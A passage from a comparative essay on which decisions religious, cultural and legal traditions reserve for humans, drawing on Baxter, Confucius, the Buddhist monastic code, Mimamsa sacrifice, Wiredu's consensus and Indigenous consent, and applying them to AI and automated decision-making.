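These descriptions cover different decisions. Whether to forgive a brother is a matter for conscience, but the decision isn't lethal and can be reversed. A hospital's choice of which patient gets the last bed concerns human life and may be irreversible, but it isn't a matter for one person's conscience alone. The September wording is the broadest in one respect, because it concerns a habit, and people can form a habit through trivial choices. The Catholic Herald (2026) had made the same argument in February, saying that people who let machines choose what to read and how to organise their day gradually lose practice in judging, and may end up asking machines what is right. Whether this happens is a psychological question that papal authority cannot settle.

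### Pastors and elders who must give account

Most Protestants do not think that forgiveness requires an ordained priest. Martin Luther held that any Christian could assure another of God's forgiveness. Protestants who want to keep pastoral decisions with a pastor therefore tend to argue from accountability, often citing the New Testament's Letter to the Hebrews, which describes leaders as watching over souls for which they will have to give account. The argument runs as follows:

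1. God has entrusted particular people to a pastor's care, and the pastor will answer to God for them.
2. Pastors cannot honestly answer for care that they did not give or oversee.
3. Therefore a pastor may accept help, but may not hand the care of the congregation to something that will never have to answer for it.

Richard Baxter, a seventeenth-century English Puritan, took the duty literally. In *The Reformed Pastor* (1656) he described seeing 15 or 16 families a week to cover a parish of more than 800 families in a year. He had an assistant, and he urged ministers with large parishes to pay for one out of their own salaries if necessary. But Baxter's assistant was also a minister who would have to give account. On this argument, a pastor could use software to keep track of who was ill or had stopped coming to church, but letting it decide whom to visit or whether to expel a member would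 be harder to defend.

The argument depends on believing in a final judgment, not on how wise the software is. It also sets a less definite limit than Leo's. In 2019 a group of American evangelicals convened by the Southern Baptists' public policy arm issued *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. They denied that people could cede their moral accountability to any present or future AI. For lethal action, though, they asked for human "oversight or review", which allows the review to take place after the person is dead.

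Eastern Orthodox monks have gone furthest in handing decisions to someone else. In *The Ladder of Divine Ascent*, a seventh-century guide that Orthodox monasteries still read during Lent, John Climacus tells a monk to give up his own will to a spiritual father. The monk should first check carefully that the man is fit to guide him, but should not keep judging him after submitting to him. Raz would have recognised this as accepting an authority. The practice also shows that some Christians have thought it better to let someone else decide for them, even about their own souls.

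The spiritual father can make these decisions for the monk because he takes on responsibility for him before God. Climacus's and Baxter's accounts both imply that whoever decides for another person must be someone who will be judged for what becomes of that person, so a machine would not qualify merely by giving better advice.

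## Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu sources on presence, intention and ritual

Baxter and Climacus asked who would answer for a soul. Early Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu texts on ritual are more often about who has to be present, or whose intention counts, than about who has the best judgment. Most of these texts concern acts such as making an offering or declaring oneself free of offences, so applying them to decisions made by software is an inference.

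### Confucius on sacrifice

The *Analects* is a collection of sayings by Confucius (551–479 BCE) and his disciples, compiled by many people over several centuries. In passage 3.12, Confucius says that if he does not take part in a sacrifice, "it is as though there were no sacrifice" (trans. Eno 2015, *The Analects of Confucius*). The usual sacrifice was an offering of food and drink to a family's dead, whom people pictured coming down to share it.

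The line doesn't mention a substitute, but Bao Xian, a commentator of the first century CE, thought it referred to one. He explained that when Confucius was ill or travelling and had somebody else perform the rite, it was the same as not sacrificing, because Confucius had not brought his own reverence to it. Other passages fit this reading. In 3.26 Confucius criticizes people who perform ceremonies without reverence or attend funerals without mourning, and in 3.4 he puts grief at a funeral above the ritual rules. These objections concern what the act itself requires, so a more skilful substitute would not answer them. Still, Bao assumed that families used substitutes, and Confucius does not forbid it.

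Confucius also cared about who had the right to perform a rite. In 2.24 he calls it toadying to sacrifice to spirits that are not one's own, and Eno explains that people had the right and duty to sacrifice only to their own ancestors. When the Ji, a clan that had taken over much of the power in Confucius's home state of Lu, sacrificed at Mount Tai, Confucius asked a disciple who worked for them whether the disciple could not have stopped it. He objected to the Ji performing the rite at all, however well they did it. Eno notes that sacrifices there belonged to the Zhou kings and to the dukes of Lu, who acted on the kings' behalf.

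Some early Chinese rites required a stand-in for a dead ancestor. The *Book of Rites*, another Confucian classic, describes a "personator" who sat in the ancestor's place and ate and drank for him. Eligibility depended on family position, so a grandson could play his grandfather, but a son could not play his father.

The best-known line in the Analects that modern readers might apply to AI is 2.12, which says that the junzi, or exemplary person, "is not a vessel". Eno notes that a vessel has a limited capacity and is fit only for certain uses. The line is about people, so it does not establish that a machine is a vessel and can never take an exemplary person's place. If its point is versatility, it counts less against a language model that drafts contracts and discusses grief than against the single-purpose programs of the past. A reader could reasonably reply that a vessel also serves purposes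 somebody else chose, though the line itself doesn't mention this. In 5.4 Confucius calls his disciple Zigong a vessel, then softens the remark by adding that he means one used in ancestral sacrifice.

### What a role reserves

Confucius taught that people have duties as somebody's child, parent, minister or ruler. The American philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont call this "Confucian role ethics" and think that a person's roles largely make them who they are. On this view, whether someone can hand a decision to another person depends on the relationship it belongs to.

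Rulers could delegate a great deal. In Analects 2.1, Confucius compares a ruler who governs by virtue to the North Star, which stays in place while the other stars revere it. Ministers do most of the work, but the duke must still choose them. In 2.19, Confucius tells Duke Ai that the people will obey if he raises the straight above the crooked. In 3.19 he says that a minister will serve loyally if the lord directs him with proper ceremony. Competence also mattered, and Confucius was pleased when a disciple he had permitted to take up a post replied that he was not yet ready for it.

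The *Analects* distinguishes practical care for one's parents from the attitude behind it. In 2.7, Confucius says that being able to look after them is not enough, because "even hounds and horses can require care". In 2.8, he says the difficult part is the expression on one's face. A son who paid for an excellent nurse or robot would not obviously break any rule in these passages, but he would fall short if he thought the payment had fulfilled his duty.

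### Serious illness and the family

Suppose a woman of 70 has a cancer that chemotherapy might hold back for a few months. Western medical ethics usually leaves the decision about treatment to her. The doctor tells her the diagnosis, and her children may advise her. They decide only if she becomes unable to, and then they should choose what she would have chosen.

Under the family-based approach common in parts of East Asia, the doctor may speak to a patient's children first. The family then decides on her treatment and how much to tell her, even when she is capable of deciding alone. Ruiping Fan, a philosopher in Hong Kong, defended this approach in a well-known 1997 article on self-determination and family-determination, arguing that the two rest on different principles of autonomy. The Western principle protects an individual's independence and her own idea of what is good for her. Under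 the East Asian principle, the family decides, and what is good for a patient is not simply whatever she wants.

The case for letting a machine decide is stronger under the Western approach than under the family-based one. If the woman is unconscious, the Western approach requires her children to predict her wishes, and relatives are not very good at this. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in 2006 and found that surrogates predicted patients' preferences correctly 68% of the time. If a program were right 80% of the time, the children would have trouble explaining why their guess should prevail. Under the family-based approach they have a better explanation, because deciding for a sick mother is part of being her child. They could consult the program, but its greater accuracy would not entitle it to decide in their place.

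That conclusion comes from modern role ethics. The *Analects* contains no rule about consent to treatment, and some of its lines suggest the opposite. In 4.18 Confucius advises children who disagree with their parents to urge them several times and, if that fails, to remain respectful and not disobey. This seems to let the cancer patient refuse chemotherapy whatever her children think, and it fits badly with hiding the diagnosis from her. Jing-Bao Nie, a historian and bioethicist, has argued that concealing a terminal illness is not a timeless Chinese custom, since Chinese doctors of earlier centuries often told patients the truth.

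Family authority can also do serious harm. In 2007 a man took his partner, Li Liyun, to a Beijing hospital when she was heavily pregnant and critically ill. Doctors wanted to perform a caesarean, but he refused to sign the consent form. The hospital did not operate without it, and Li and the baby died. China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, requires doctors to get the patient's own consent to surgery. They turn to close relatives when explaining matters to the patient is impossible or "inappropriate", a word that leaves families considerable room to decide for the patient.

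Some Confucian philosophers who write about AI are open to machines taking on social roles. JeeLoo Liu has proposed a "Confucian robotic ethics", with rules that engineers would build into robots. The first rule requires a robot to fulfil its assigned role. She sees no barrier in principle to a machine acting well in a role, though an employer can assign a robot the role of nurse but not that of daughter. Pak-Hang Wong is more concerned about the effect on people. In his 2019 article "Rituals and Machines", he fears that they will lose moral skills as they deal with machines instead of one another, and he looks to Confucian ritual as a way to keep practising those skills.

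### Intention in Buddhist ethics

In Buddhist teaching, karma is action that has moral consequences for the person who does it. In the *Anguttara Nikaya*, an early collection of discourses, the Buddha identifies karma with *cetana*, translated as intention or volition. In a traditional story, a blind monk stepped on insects as he paced up and down. When other monks complained, the Buddha replied that the blind monk had done no wrong because he had not meant to kill the insects.

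Verse 165 of the *Dhammapada*, a collection of the Buddha's sayings in verse, also treats moral progress as personal. People do evil and become pure by themselves, and in Max Müller's translation "no one can purify another". Many Buddhists dedicate the merit of a good deed to dead relatives, which seems to conflict with the verse. Commentators in Theravada, the older tradition found mainly in Sri Lanka and Southeast Asia, reconciled the two by saying that the dead benefit through their own act of rejoicing in the gift. Shinran, the thirteenth-century founder of Japan's largest Pure Land school, departed much further from the verse. He taught that people cannot free themselves by their own efforts and must rely on the vow of the Buddha Amida.

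The Buddhist monastic code assigns responsibility when one person acts on another's orders. If one monk tells another to kill a particular man, and he does, both must be expelled. If the killer mistakes someone else for the intended victim, only the killer is expelled, because the monk who gave the order never intended that death. The rabbis generally held the agent liable, rather than the person who gave the order, because the agent could have refused.

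A monk also loses his place in the order if he digs a pit to kill whoever falls in and someone dies in it, even if he was miles away at the time. The nearest modern equivalent is someone who switches on an autonomous weapon and leaves it to find its targets. This comparison is an inference, and it supports holding the person responsible better than it supports a ban on delegation. Under the code, digging the pit is as bad as stabbing the victim, but there is no separate objection to letting the trap determine who dies.

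### How an absent monk takes part

Buddhist monks meet twice a month for a ceremony called the uposatha, at which they recite their rules. Everyone within the monastery's boundary has to take part, and each must be free of unconfessed offences. A sick monk can declare his purity through another monk, under conditions that Rhys Davids, in *Vinaya (2): The Mahavagga*, translates from the Pali:

1. The sick monk goes to one other monk, bares a shoulder, squats, joins his hands and asks him to carry the declaration. He may do this in words or by gesture.
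2. If he cannot manage it, the others carry him to the meeting on his bed or chair.
3. If moving him might make him worse or kill him, the whole assembly goes to him.
4. In no case may they hold the ceremony with an incomplete assembly.

Under the rules, the sick monk's declaration arrives when his messenger reaches the assembly, even if nobody hears it. If the messenger leaves or dies on the way, it has not arrived. If he reaches the assembly and then falls asleep, forgets, or becomes absorbed in meditation, it has arrived. It also counts if he keeps quiet on purpose, but he has then committed an offence.

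The messenger delivers a statement that only the sick monk could make and decides nothing himself, much as the proxy at a Catholic wedding delivers the absent partner's consent. In its next chapter, *Vinaya (2): The Mahavagga* applies the same rules to the assembly's official business, except that the sick monk sends his consent instead. He gives up more by doing this, because any monk in good standing who attends can block an official act by objecting. A monk who has sent his consent loses that chance, and he commits an offence if he later complains about a lawful act.

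Another chapter of *Vinaya (2): The Mahavagga* limits the use of proxies in small groups. Where only three monks live together, one may not send his declaration and leave the other two to hold the ceremony. Where only two do, one may not send his and leave the other to observe the day alone. Official acts also require a quorum, and a monk hovering in the air by supernatural power does not count towards it. Four monks are enough for most business, but an ordination takes ten in the central Ganges region and five in remoter places, and restoring a monk after certain serious offences takes 20.

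A monk's purity did not excuse him from the ceremony either. Kapphina, who had freed himself from every fault, wondered whether he needed to go. The Buddha told him to, asking who would honour the ceremony if people like him did not. This suggests that the ceremony was meant to do more than establish that Kapphina was pure. A version of the story in the Tibetan canon is listed as "A Narrative on the Need for Quorum" in 84000's *The Chapter on the Restoration Rite*.

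The early Buddhist order delegated some real decisions. According to 84000, the Buddha let other monks ordain people without him after an aspirant died while travelling to him for ordination. Competence mattered a good deal in difficult cases. When a dispute stalled in endless speeches, the assembly could refer it to a committee, whose members had to be virtuous, learned and expert in the rules. About a century after the Buddha's death, by the traditional account, a committee of eight monks settled a quarrel over ten practices that relaxed the rules, and one of them then went through the answers again before the full assembly.

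### Could a machine join the assembly?

The list of those who cannot carry a sick monk's declaration includes a messenger who turns out to be an animal. The rule goes back to a story about a naga, a serpent with magical powers, who was ashamed of being a serpent and took the form of a young man to become a monk. He behaved well, but when he fell asleep he returned to his own shape and terrified his room-mate. The Buddha told him kindly that nagas could not grow in the monastic discipline, and that he should keep the holy days as a serpent in the hope of being reborn as a human.

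The naga resembles the golem that the rabbis discussed, but he could talk and sincerely wanted to be a monk. Taken literally, the story implies that neither intelligence nor good intentions would qualify a machine to count toward the quorum. A literal reading of the rules on messengers would also exclude a phone, even though it would deliver the declaration more reliably than a monk who might fall asleep. These are also inferences, because the code has no rules about devices.

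Several Buddhist thinkers nevertheless see no barrier in principle to a machine having a moral life. Buddhists deny that humans have a permanent self or soul, so they can't exclude machines merely for lacking one, as many Catholics would. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote in *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974) that robots have the buddha-nature, the potential to become a buddha. The Dalai Lama, in talks with scientists published in 1992, did not rule out that a stream of consciousness could one day enter a computer. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom argued in 2020 that designers should aim for "machine enlightenment", in which a system is both ethically and technically excellent.

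Peter Hershock, in *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021), is more concerned with what happens to users. He thinks systems that anticipate people's wishes capture their attention and weaken their ability to choose differently. If intention makes an act count morally, that would be a serious loss, even if every recommendation were good. Hershock's worry, like Susienka's about citizens, depends partly on facts about psychology that no classical text can supply.

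### The sacrificer and the hired priests

The History of Philosophy podcast interview *Elisa Freschi on Mimamsa* explains that Mimamsa is the Hindu school devoted to interpreting the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures. Its scholars needed to know exactly what the Vedic commands required, including who had to carry them out. A sacrifice was usually for the benefit of one householder, the sacrificer, who wanted a result such as heaven, rain or cattle. But he hired priests to do most of the work, up to 16 or 17 for the larger rites.

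This puzzled the school. Its founding text, Jaimini's *Mimamsa Sutras*, takes up the problem in book 3, and the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The Veda commands that someone who desires heaven should sacrifice, and the result of an act goes to whoever performs it. The sacrificer should therefore do everything himself.
2. But the Veda also commands him to hire priests and pay them a fee, and nobody can hire himself. Other people must therefore do some of the work.
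3. A sacrifice consists in giving up something for a deity, and only its owner can give it up. The sacrificer must therefore do this part himself, and the priests can do the rest.

The third step depends on how Mimamsa scholars defined the sacrifice. They held that the sacrifice itself was *tyaga*, the relinquishment, which the sacrificer expresses in a short formula. If the offering is to Agni, the god of fire, he says that it is for Agni and is "not mine". They counted pouring butter into the fire as a further act, which a priest could perform.

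For one offering at the new or full moon, the work divides as follows:

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Deciding to sacrifice, and for what result | The sacrificer |
| Choosing, hiring and paying the priests | The sacrificer |
| Reciting the verses that invite the god | The *hotr* priest |
| Pouring the offering into the fire | The *adhvaryu* priest |
| Watching for mistakes | The *brahman* priest |
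| Giving up the offering | The sacrificer |

The priests' role depended largely on competence. *Śrauta Sacrifices*, a chapter of a modern history of Hindu law and ritual, notes that each kind of priest used the formulas from the collection he had studied. Status also mattered, since only Brahmins could officiate. The sacrificer needed a different status. A commentary on the *Apastamba Yajna-paribhasa-sutras* says he normally had to be married and have finished studying the Veda, although it records exceptions for a tribal chieftain and for a student who had broken his vow of chastity and had to offer a donkey.

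In the *Shatapatha Brahmana*, an ancient ritual commentary, the words of a rite show whose sacrifice it is, even when a priest performs the act. Kanda I, adhyaya 8, brahmana 3 describes the separation of two offering spoons. A sacrificer who separates them himself says "May I be victorious". If the *adhvaryu*, a priest he employs, does it for him, the priest says "May this sacrificer be victorious", so the benefit still goes to the sacrificer.

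### What happens without the sacrificer

Mimamsa allowed many substitutes for materials, such as a similar wild grain if rice ran out. *Karma Mimansa*, a modern study of the school, mentions a ruler or warrior who pays for a sacrifice of soma, a sacred drink. Because only Brahmins may consume the remnants, the priests give him a different drink. But nobody could replace the sacrificer, and his death destroyed the rite.

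The exception was the *sattra*, a long sacrifice that a group of Brahmins performed, each acting as both priest and sacrificer. If one of them fell ill or died, *Karma Mimansa* explains, another priest could take his place but got no share of the result. The replacement supplied labour without becoming one of the sacrificers. Because the participants worked for themselves, they paid no ordinary fee. Pontillo (2023) discusses a Vedic phrase suggesting that they offered their own selves instead.

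The rules on presence were a little more flexible than those on relinquishment. Under the ritual manuals, a householder away on a journey had to face the direction of his sacred fires at the proper time and recite his own part. Epic poets allowed more flexibility. In the last book of the *Ramayana*, King Rama, who has banished his wife Sita, performs a great sacrifice with a golden statue of her at his side, because the rite requires a wife. A poem is weaker evidence than a ritual manual, but its audience evidently accepted the statue.

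Hindu scholars disagreed about whether a sacrificer, who paid a priest to perform the ritual, had to do the meditations that made it more effective. The ancient teacher Atreya assigned them to the sacrificer, since he would enjoy the result. *The Vedanta Sutras of Badarayana*, translated by Thibaut, gives the opposing view of the teacher Audulomi, that the meditations are the priest's work because the sacrificer pays him for the whole job. Some Vedanta thinkers therefore let a householder pay a priest to meditate for him.

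Outward behaviour was also not enough to make someone a sacrificer. Shabara, whose commentary on Jaimini is the oldest to survive, considered whether animals could perform rites. One argument that they could was that dogs fast on the fourteenth day of the lunar fortnight and hawks on the eighth. Shabara replied that animals do not know the Veda and want only what is near at hand, so they must go without food for some other reason, such as illness. The same reply would apply to a machine that recited the formula of relinquishment perfectly, and the machine would also have to own the butter it offered.

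### Mimamsa and modern machines

A robot that poured the butter would be doing a priest's job, so it would not take over the sacrificer's own act. It might still not qualify as a priest, because it is not a Brahmin and cannot accept a fee. Jaimini and Shabara applied neither point to machines, and the robots that wave lamps in Indian temples belong to a later style of worship with different rules.

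Computers have helped with the school's reasoning. In 2015 Agata Ciabattoni, Elisa Freschi and colleagues turned several Mimamsa principles about commands into a formal logic. They tested it on the old puzzle of how the Veda can forbid harming any living being and also describe a rite for harming an enemy. Software can use such a logic to work out what follows from a set of commands. This is a scholar's task, which a sacrificer could always leave to others.

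Subhash Kak, a computer scientist who also writes on Indian philosophy, draws a firmer line in "The Limits to Machine Consciousness" (2021), arguing that computation cannot produce awareness. If he is right, no machine could want heaven or intend to give anything up. But a sacrificer needs more than awareness. The priest is fully conscious and knows the rite better than the sacrificer does, yet he cannot give up butter that belongs to someone else.

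Because people can relinquish only what they own, the rule extends most naturally to decisions to give up something of one's own. Software can match a kidney to a patient and surgeons can remove it, but only the donor can give it. The rule is harder to apply to a parole board, whose members do not own the prisoner's freedom. It also does not ensure that people understand what they are doing. Many householders have repeated the Sanskrit formula after a priest without understanding it, and a donor can sign a form in the same way.

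## African and Indigenous accounts of decisions that belong to a community

When a people holds land or sacred knowledge in common, no one person can give it up, unlike the butter a Mimamsa sacrificer offers, which belongs to him alone. A chief or official who decides alone about what is held in common may therefore break the rules as seriously as a machine making the decision would.

### Wiredu on consensus

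The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu (1931–2022) gave the best-known account of such rules in African philosophy. He took his main example from the Ashanti, one of the Akan peoples who make up nearly half of Ghana's population. Wiredu (1998), in *Demokratie und Konsens in traditioneller afrikanischer Philosophie*, describes their traditional government roughly as follows:

1. People in a town who shared a female ancestor formed a lineage, which agreed on a head through discussion, without a formal vote.
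2. The head sat on the town council and had to consult the lineage's adults about important matters.
3. The council, with a chief presiding, talked until it reached agreement.
4. Town councils sent representatives to district councils, which sent theirs to a national council under the Ashanti king. These also decided by consensus.

The chief came from a royal family, but the council and the public had to approve him. His word was law only when it expressed the council's consensus, and a chief who kept imposing his own will was likely to lose his position. According to an Akan saying, one head does not hold council. Even a wise chief cannot deliberate alone, and neither could a computer that replaced him.

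Wiredu also thought that a majority vote was not enough. Suppose a council of nine lineage heads votes five to four to move the market. All nine lineages are represented, but the four that were outvoted have no share in the decision. According to Wiredu, the Ashanti considered a share in decisions a basic human right. In *Democracy by Consensus*, he bases this right on a moral right not to have one's interests affected without one's consent, as long as other people's rights are respected.

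Wiredu did not expect everyone to end up with the same opinion. The nine heads might still disagree about the best place for the market but settle on a site they all accept. Some questions, such as whether to go to war, have no halfway answer. The minority then has to set aside its doubts voluntarily, which he thought people would do if the same group was not always in the minority.

Wiredu's account has a fairly clear implication for machines, though he was not writing about them. A program might find a market site that all nine heads would accept, and do so faster than they could, but the site would be only a proposal until they accepted it.

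Critics have questioned how accurately Wiredu described the past. Emmanuel Chukwudi Eze doubted that people were persuaded mainly by reasoned discussion, since they believed that the chief linked them to their ancestors. *Critical Reflections On Wiredu’s Consensual Democracy* similarly objects that he neglects oaths, covenants and belief in the supernatural. If people kept agreements partly because they feared the ancestors, a modern assembly that copied only the discussion might make agreements that don't last. Appeals to consensus can also serve the powerful. Wiredu himself noted the irony that Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia and Julius Nyerere of Tanzania praised traditional consensus while defending one-party states.

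Wiredu conceded that these societies were not "paradigms of unbroken harmony" and that some, such as the Bemba of Zambia, cared less about consensus than the Ashanti did. The philosopher Ani replies to the critics that an ideal can improve a society that never fully achieves it. This defends Wiredu's proposals for modern Africa better than it defends his history. But the case against one person deciding alone depends on only part of that history, namely that the Ashanti expected chiefs to follow their councils and could remove those who didn't.

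### Ubuntu and automated decisions

Ubuntu is an ethic from southern Africa, usually summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". Like Confucian role ethics, it holds that relationships make people who they are. In ubuntu, people become fully persons through how they treat others, and they may fail to become so.

In a 2020 paper, the computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi used Ubuntu to criticize automated decision-making. He argued that AI developers had inherited a Western view of persons as rational individuals. According to Wright's *Research summary* (2020), Mhlambi thinks that people acquire personhood by serving their community, lose it by harming the community, and can regain it. Predictive policing, which uses data to guess where crime will happen or who will commit it, separates people from their relationships with the community and treats them as collections of data points.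 On this view, predictive policing can wrong people even when its predictions are correct.

Someone who applied Ubuntu to Calvin Alexander's parole case in Louisiana would ask whether he could restore his relations with other people, and those people would have to help answer the question. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A* (2020), Mhlambi says that a process that seeks fairness and consensus is "always going to be slow", and that this is fine.

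Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher in South Africa, asks a different question in a chapter of Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021). He wants to know how engineers should program machines, and argues that they should not simply tell them to produce the most well-being. He gives four reasons that he considers characteristic of African ethics:

1. **Human dignity.** A driverless car should not run over a pedestrian to get two dying passengers to hospital in time.
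2. **Group rights.** An automated weapon should not help a large population enslave a small people for its minerals, even if the total benefit is greater.
3. **Family first.** A household robot should rescue its owner's mother before a visitor.
4. **Self-sacrifice.** A parent may set the robot to save a sick child first, even if saving the parent would do slightly more good overall.

A well-programmed machine could respect all four, so Metz's argument reserves no decision for people. His second reason comes closest, because if a people has rights as a group, somebody has to exercise them on its behalf. Metz mentions the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights (1981), which gives peoples rights over their natural resources and development.

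Other scholars complain that writers on AI use Ubuntu too vaguely. In *Ethics of AI in Africa*, Yilma (2025) examined five national AI strategies and found that only Benin's refers to Ubuntu, and only indirectly. He adds that solidarity and consensus are not unique to Africa. In the University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh describes a common pattern in which an author lists the problems with AI, introduces Ubuntu as the remedy, and then praises care and harmony without saying what anyone should do differently. He also discusses Mensah and van Wynsberghe's warning that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can keep women marginalized.

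Nyamnjoh replies that Ubuntu does change something when applied to consent. Data about one person often reveals something about their relatives and neighbours, so one person's agreement is not enough to justify using it. Communities would need a collective way to agree and to supervise what happens afterwards. This can be tested by asking a company whether such a procedure exists and whether the community can refuse. It is less clear who should speak for the community when its members disagree, and "harmony" can be used as a reason to silence those who object.

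### Free, prior and informed consent

International law has a more detailed version of collective consent. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) says states must consult the peoples concerned, through their own representative institutions, to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting measures that may affect them. "Free" means without pressure, and "prior" means before the decision. The declaration also forbids relocating a people without its consent.

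Governments dispute whether this amounts to a veto. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on the subject, wrote in 2009 that it was not a general veto, though he thought some projects could not go ahead without consent. Even if a state may sometimes overrule a people, it cannot consent on their behalf. An official who approves a mine after a people has refused it has overridden their decision, and should not record the approval as their agreement.

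Courts have gone further in particular cases. In 2007 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Suriname had to obtain the consent of the Saramaka, according to their customs, for large projects with a major impact on their territory. The Saramaka are descendants of Africans who escaped from slavery. The court added in 2008 that the Saramaka, not the state, must decide who represents them. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights applied the same standard to Kenya in 2010, after the government evicted the Endorois from their land around Lake Bogoria to make a game reserve.

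In 2012 the Inter-American Court heard a case brought by the Kichwa people of Sarayaku, in the Ecuadorian Amazon, about oil exploration on their land. According to testimony, people had to sign a list to receive medical care, and the list later became a letter of support for the oil company. Even if every signature was genuine, together they did not amount to the community's consent. The court held that Ecuador could not delegate its duty to consult to a private company.

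### Custodians of knowledge and data

In 1988 Australia's Reserve Bank issued a ten-dollar note showing a Morning Star Pole, a ceremonial object made by Terry Yumbulul of the Galpu clan in Arnhem Land. He was initiated and had earned the right to make such poles, and he had signed a licence for this one. Other members of his clan criticized him for letting the bank reproduce it, because in their view the decision wasn't his to make alone. A judge upheld the licence in 1991, but remarked that Australian copyright law did not adequately recognise the claims of Aboriginal communities.

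A person may also know something without having the right to pass it on. In 1976 Pitjantjatjara men won a court order that stopped a book by the anthropologist Charles Mountford from being sold in Australia's Northern Territory. The book contained secret religious knowledge that elders had shared with him in confidence decades earlier. A language model trained on that book would be in a similar position to Mountford. If it reproduced the material, doing so accurately would make the breach worse.

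Custodians can still use software to carry out their decisions. The Warumungu community in Tennant Creek worked with researchers on a digital archive called Mukurtu. The community sets the rules for who may see material, such as whether only women may see a photograph, and the software applies those rules thousands of times.

The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance issued in 2019, extend this kind of authority to data. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. "Authority to control" means a people should be able to govern data about its members, lands and culture, including by giving or refusing consent to the data's use. The principles supplement an earlier set, FAIR, which encourages scientists to make data easy to find and reuse.

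A dispute that predates CARE shows why individual consent and privacy are not enough. In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai Tribe, who were worried about diabetes in their community in and around the Grand Canyon. Donors signed broad consent forms. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. Removing the donors' names would not have helped, because the findings were about the Havasupai as a people. The university settled in 2010, paying $700,000 and returning the remaining blood.

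### Machines as kin

In the 2018 essay "Making Kin with the Machines", the Indigenous writers Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to ask whether AI could belong to a circle of relationships that already includes animals, winds and stones. They do not start by separating humans from machines, and they hope people will treat machines with respect, not as tools or slaves.

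Pechawis, who is Cree, explains that the Plains Cree language divides things into animate and inanimate, but that neither category is better and things can move between them. Some toys are animate only while a child is playing with them. Animate and inanimate things both have a place in *wahkohtowin*, or kinship. Kite, who is Oglala Lakota, holds that a good relationship with a computer has to begin with how people treat the place where they mine the stones and metals used to make it.

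Lewis also edited the *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence* position paper (2020), which came out of two workshops in Hawaii. Its contributors came from several nations and said they were not offering a single Indigenous view. They asked developers to work with particular communities, follow their protocols and respect their control of data. One contributor, the Māori scholar Hēmi Whaanga, asked whether AI might be a new coloniser. Some writers on Ubuntu are also doubtful about close relations with machines. In *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, Naidoo (2026) writes that chatbots simulate human social life without sharing in it.

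A community can regard something as kin without giving it authority. Māori of the Whanganui River regard the river as an ancestor, and New Zealand made it a legal person in 2017, but two people speak for it. A community could likewise owe respect to a machine without letting it allocate land. If a company owns the machine, the community would also have to ask whose interests the machine serves.

### A health fund for a self-governing people

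Suppose a government agency has $10 million a year to spend on health care for a self-governing people of 8,000, who live in five villages. It uses a program to estimate which services would prevent the most hospital stays. The program's plan puts $8 million into a clinic in the largest village and closes a small birth centre in the most remote one. The people's council objects that nobody consulted it.

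The agency might first check the program for errors and find that it had undercounted births in the remote village. If a corrected version kept the centre open, some families would be much better off, but the council would still have had no say.

The agency might then appoint an official to review every allocation. She reads the file carefully, visits the villages and moves $1 million back to the birth centre. An individual right to human review would help a patient whom the program had wrongly refused treatment, because that patient wants somebody to look at the case again. But the council objects to having the people's priorities set from outside, and the official has no more authority to set them than the program had.

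Hiring an official from the community doesn't solve this either. She may understand the villages much better, but the agency chose her, and one person can't deliberate as a council. It also wouldn't be enough to show the council a finished plan and give it two weeks to comment. The agency must get the council's consent before the decision is made, and the council must be able to refuse.

The agency still needs human officials to meet the council and explain the budget, and they must have the power to change the plan in response. An official who can only read out the program's results cannot negotiate. However, the officials' involvement cannot replace the council's decision.

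A better arrangement would transfer the money and let the people decide how to spend it. The United States has allowed something close to this since 1975, when Congress let tribes take over federal health programmes. Tribes now manage more than half of the Indian Health Service's budget. The council could still use the agency's program to compare plans, and might choose to keep the birth centre even if a larger clinic would prevent 30 more hospital stays a year. A patient who ended up in hospital as a result could fairly ask the council to justify that choice.

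Transferring the money still requires someone to divide it. If the agency has $100 million for 12 peoples, none of them has the right to set the others' shares. They could negotiate a formula, but if all 12 must agree, one council could delay every budget. The agency would probably need a temporary rule, such as last year's shares, to keep clinics open in the meantime.

The other difficulty is that the council might consist mostly of older men from the largest village, while the people who need the birth centre are young women from the smallest. Wiredu's standard would count against such a council, because the women would have no share in the decision. But if the agency stepped in to protect them, it would again be deciding for the community. The women would have a stronger claim to change the council's procedures than the agency would.

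The council might also decide to let the program allocate the money. If the people's own law allowed this, the objection that an outsider had taken the decision would no longer apply. On Wiredu's account, though, the council would still have to discuss what the program should aim for and be able to take the decision back. Simply approving the program's results each year would not count as holding council.

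## What states reserve for human judges and officials

When a state reserves a decision for a human, it usually does so in an official text, so anyone can check what governments and courts have committed to. In 1978, for example, French legislators barred courts from basing a ruling that assessed someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Most rules about judges are much newer. Judges began consulting ChatGPT soon after OpenAI released it in November 2022, and several judiciaries have since put in writing what judges may not use it for.

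### China and Colombia

Article 5 of the Chinese Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reads, in the official English version, "AI shall not make judicial decision substituting for the judge in any case". The rule applies nationwide, however far technology advances. The court's stated reason is that whoever makes a decision should be accountable for it. The court issued the *Opinions* eight days after ChatGPT came out, although Chinese courts had been using other software for years.

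Software is allowed to review evidence, find similar cases and generate legal documents, and the court wants it to support every stage of a case by 2030. It is also allowed to issue a warning when a ruling departs from the usual standards. A judge who receives a warning is still free to decide, but may find it safer to agree with the software.

Article 5 also reserves decisions for "the judicature", which is an institution, so the people who decide a case may not be the ones who heard it. In China, a committee of senior judges can decide a difficult case that most of them did not hear.

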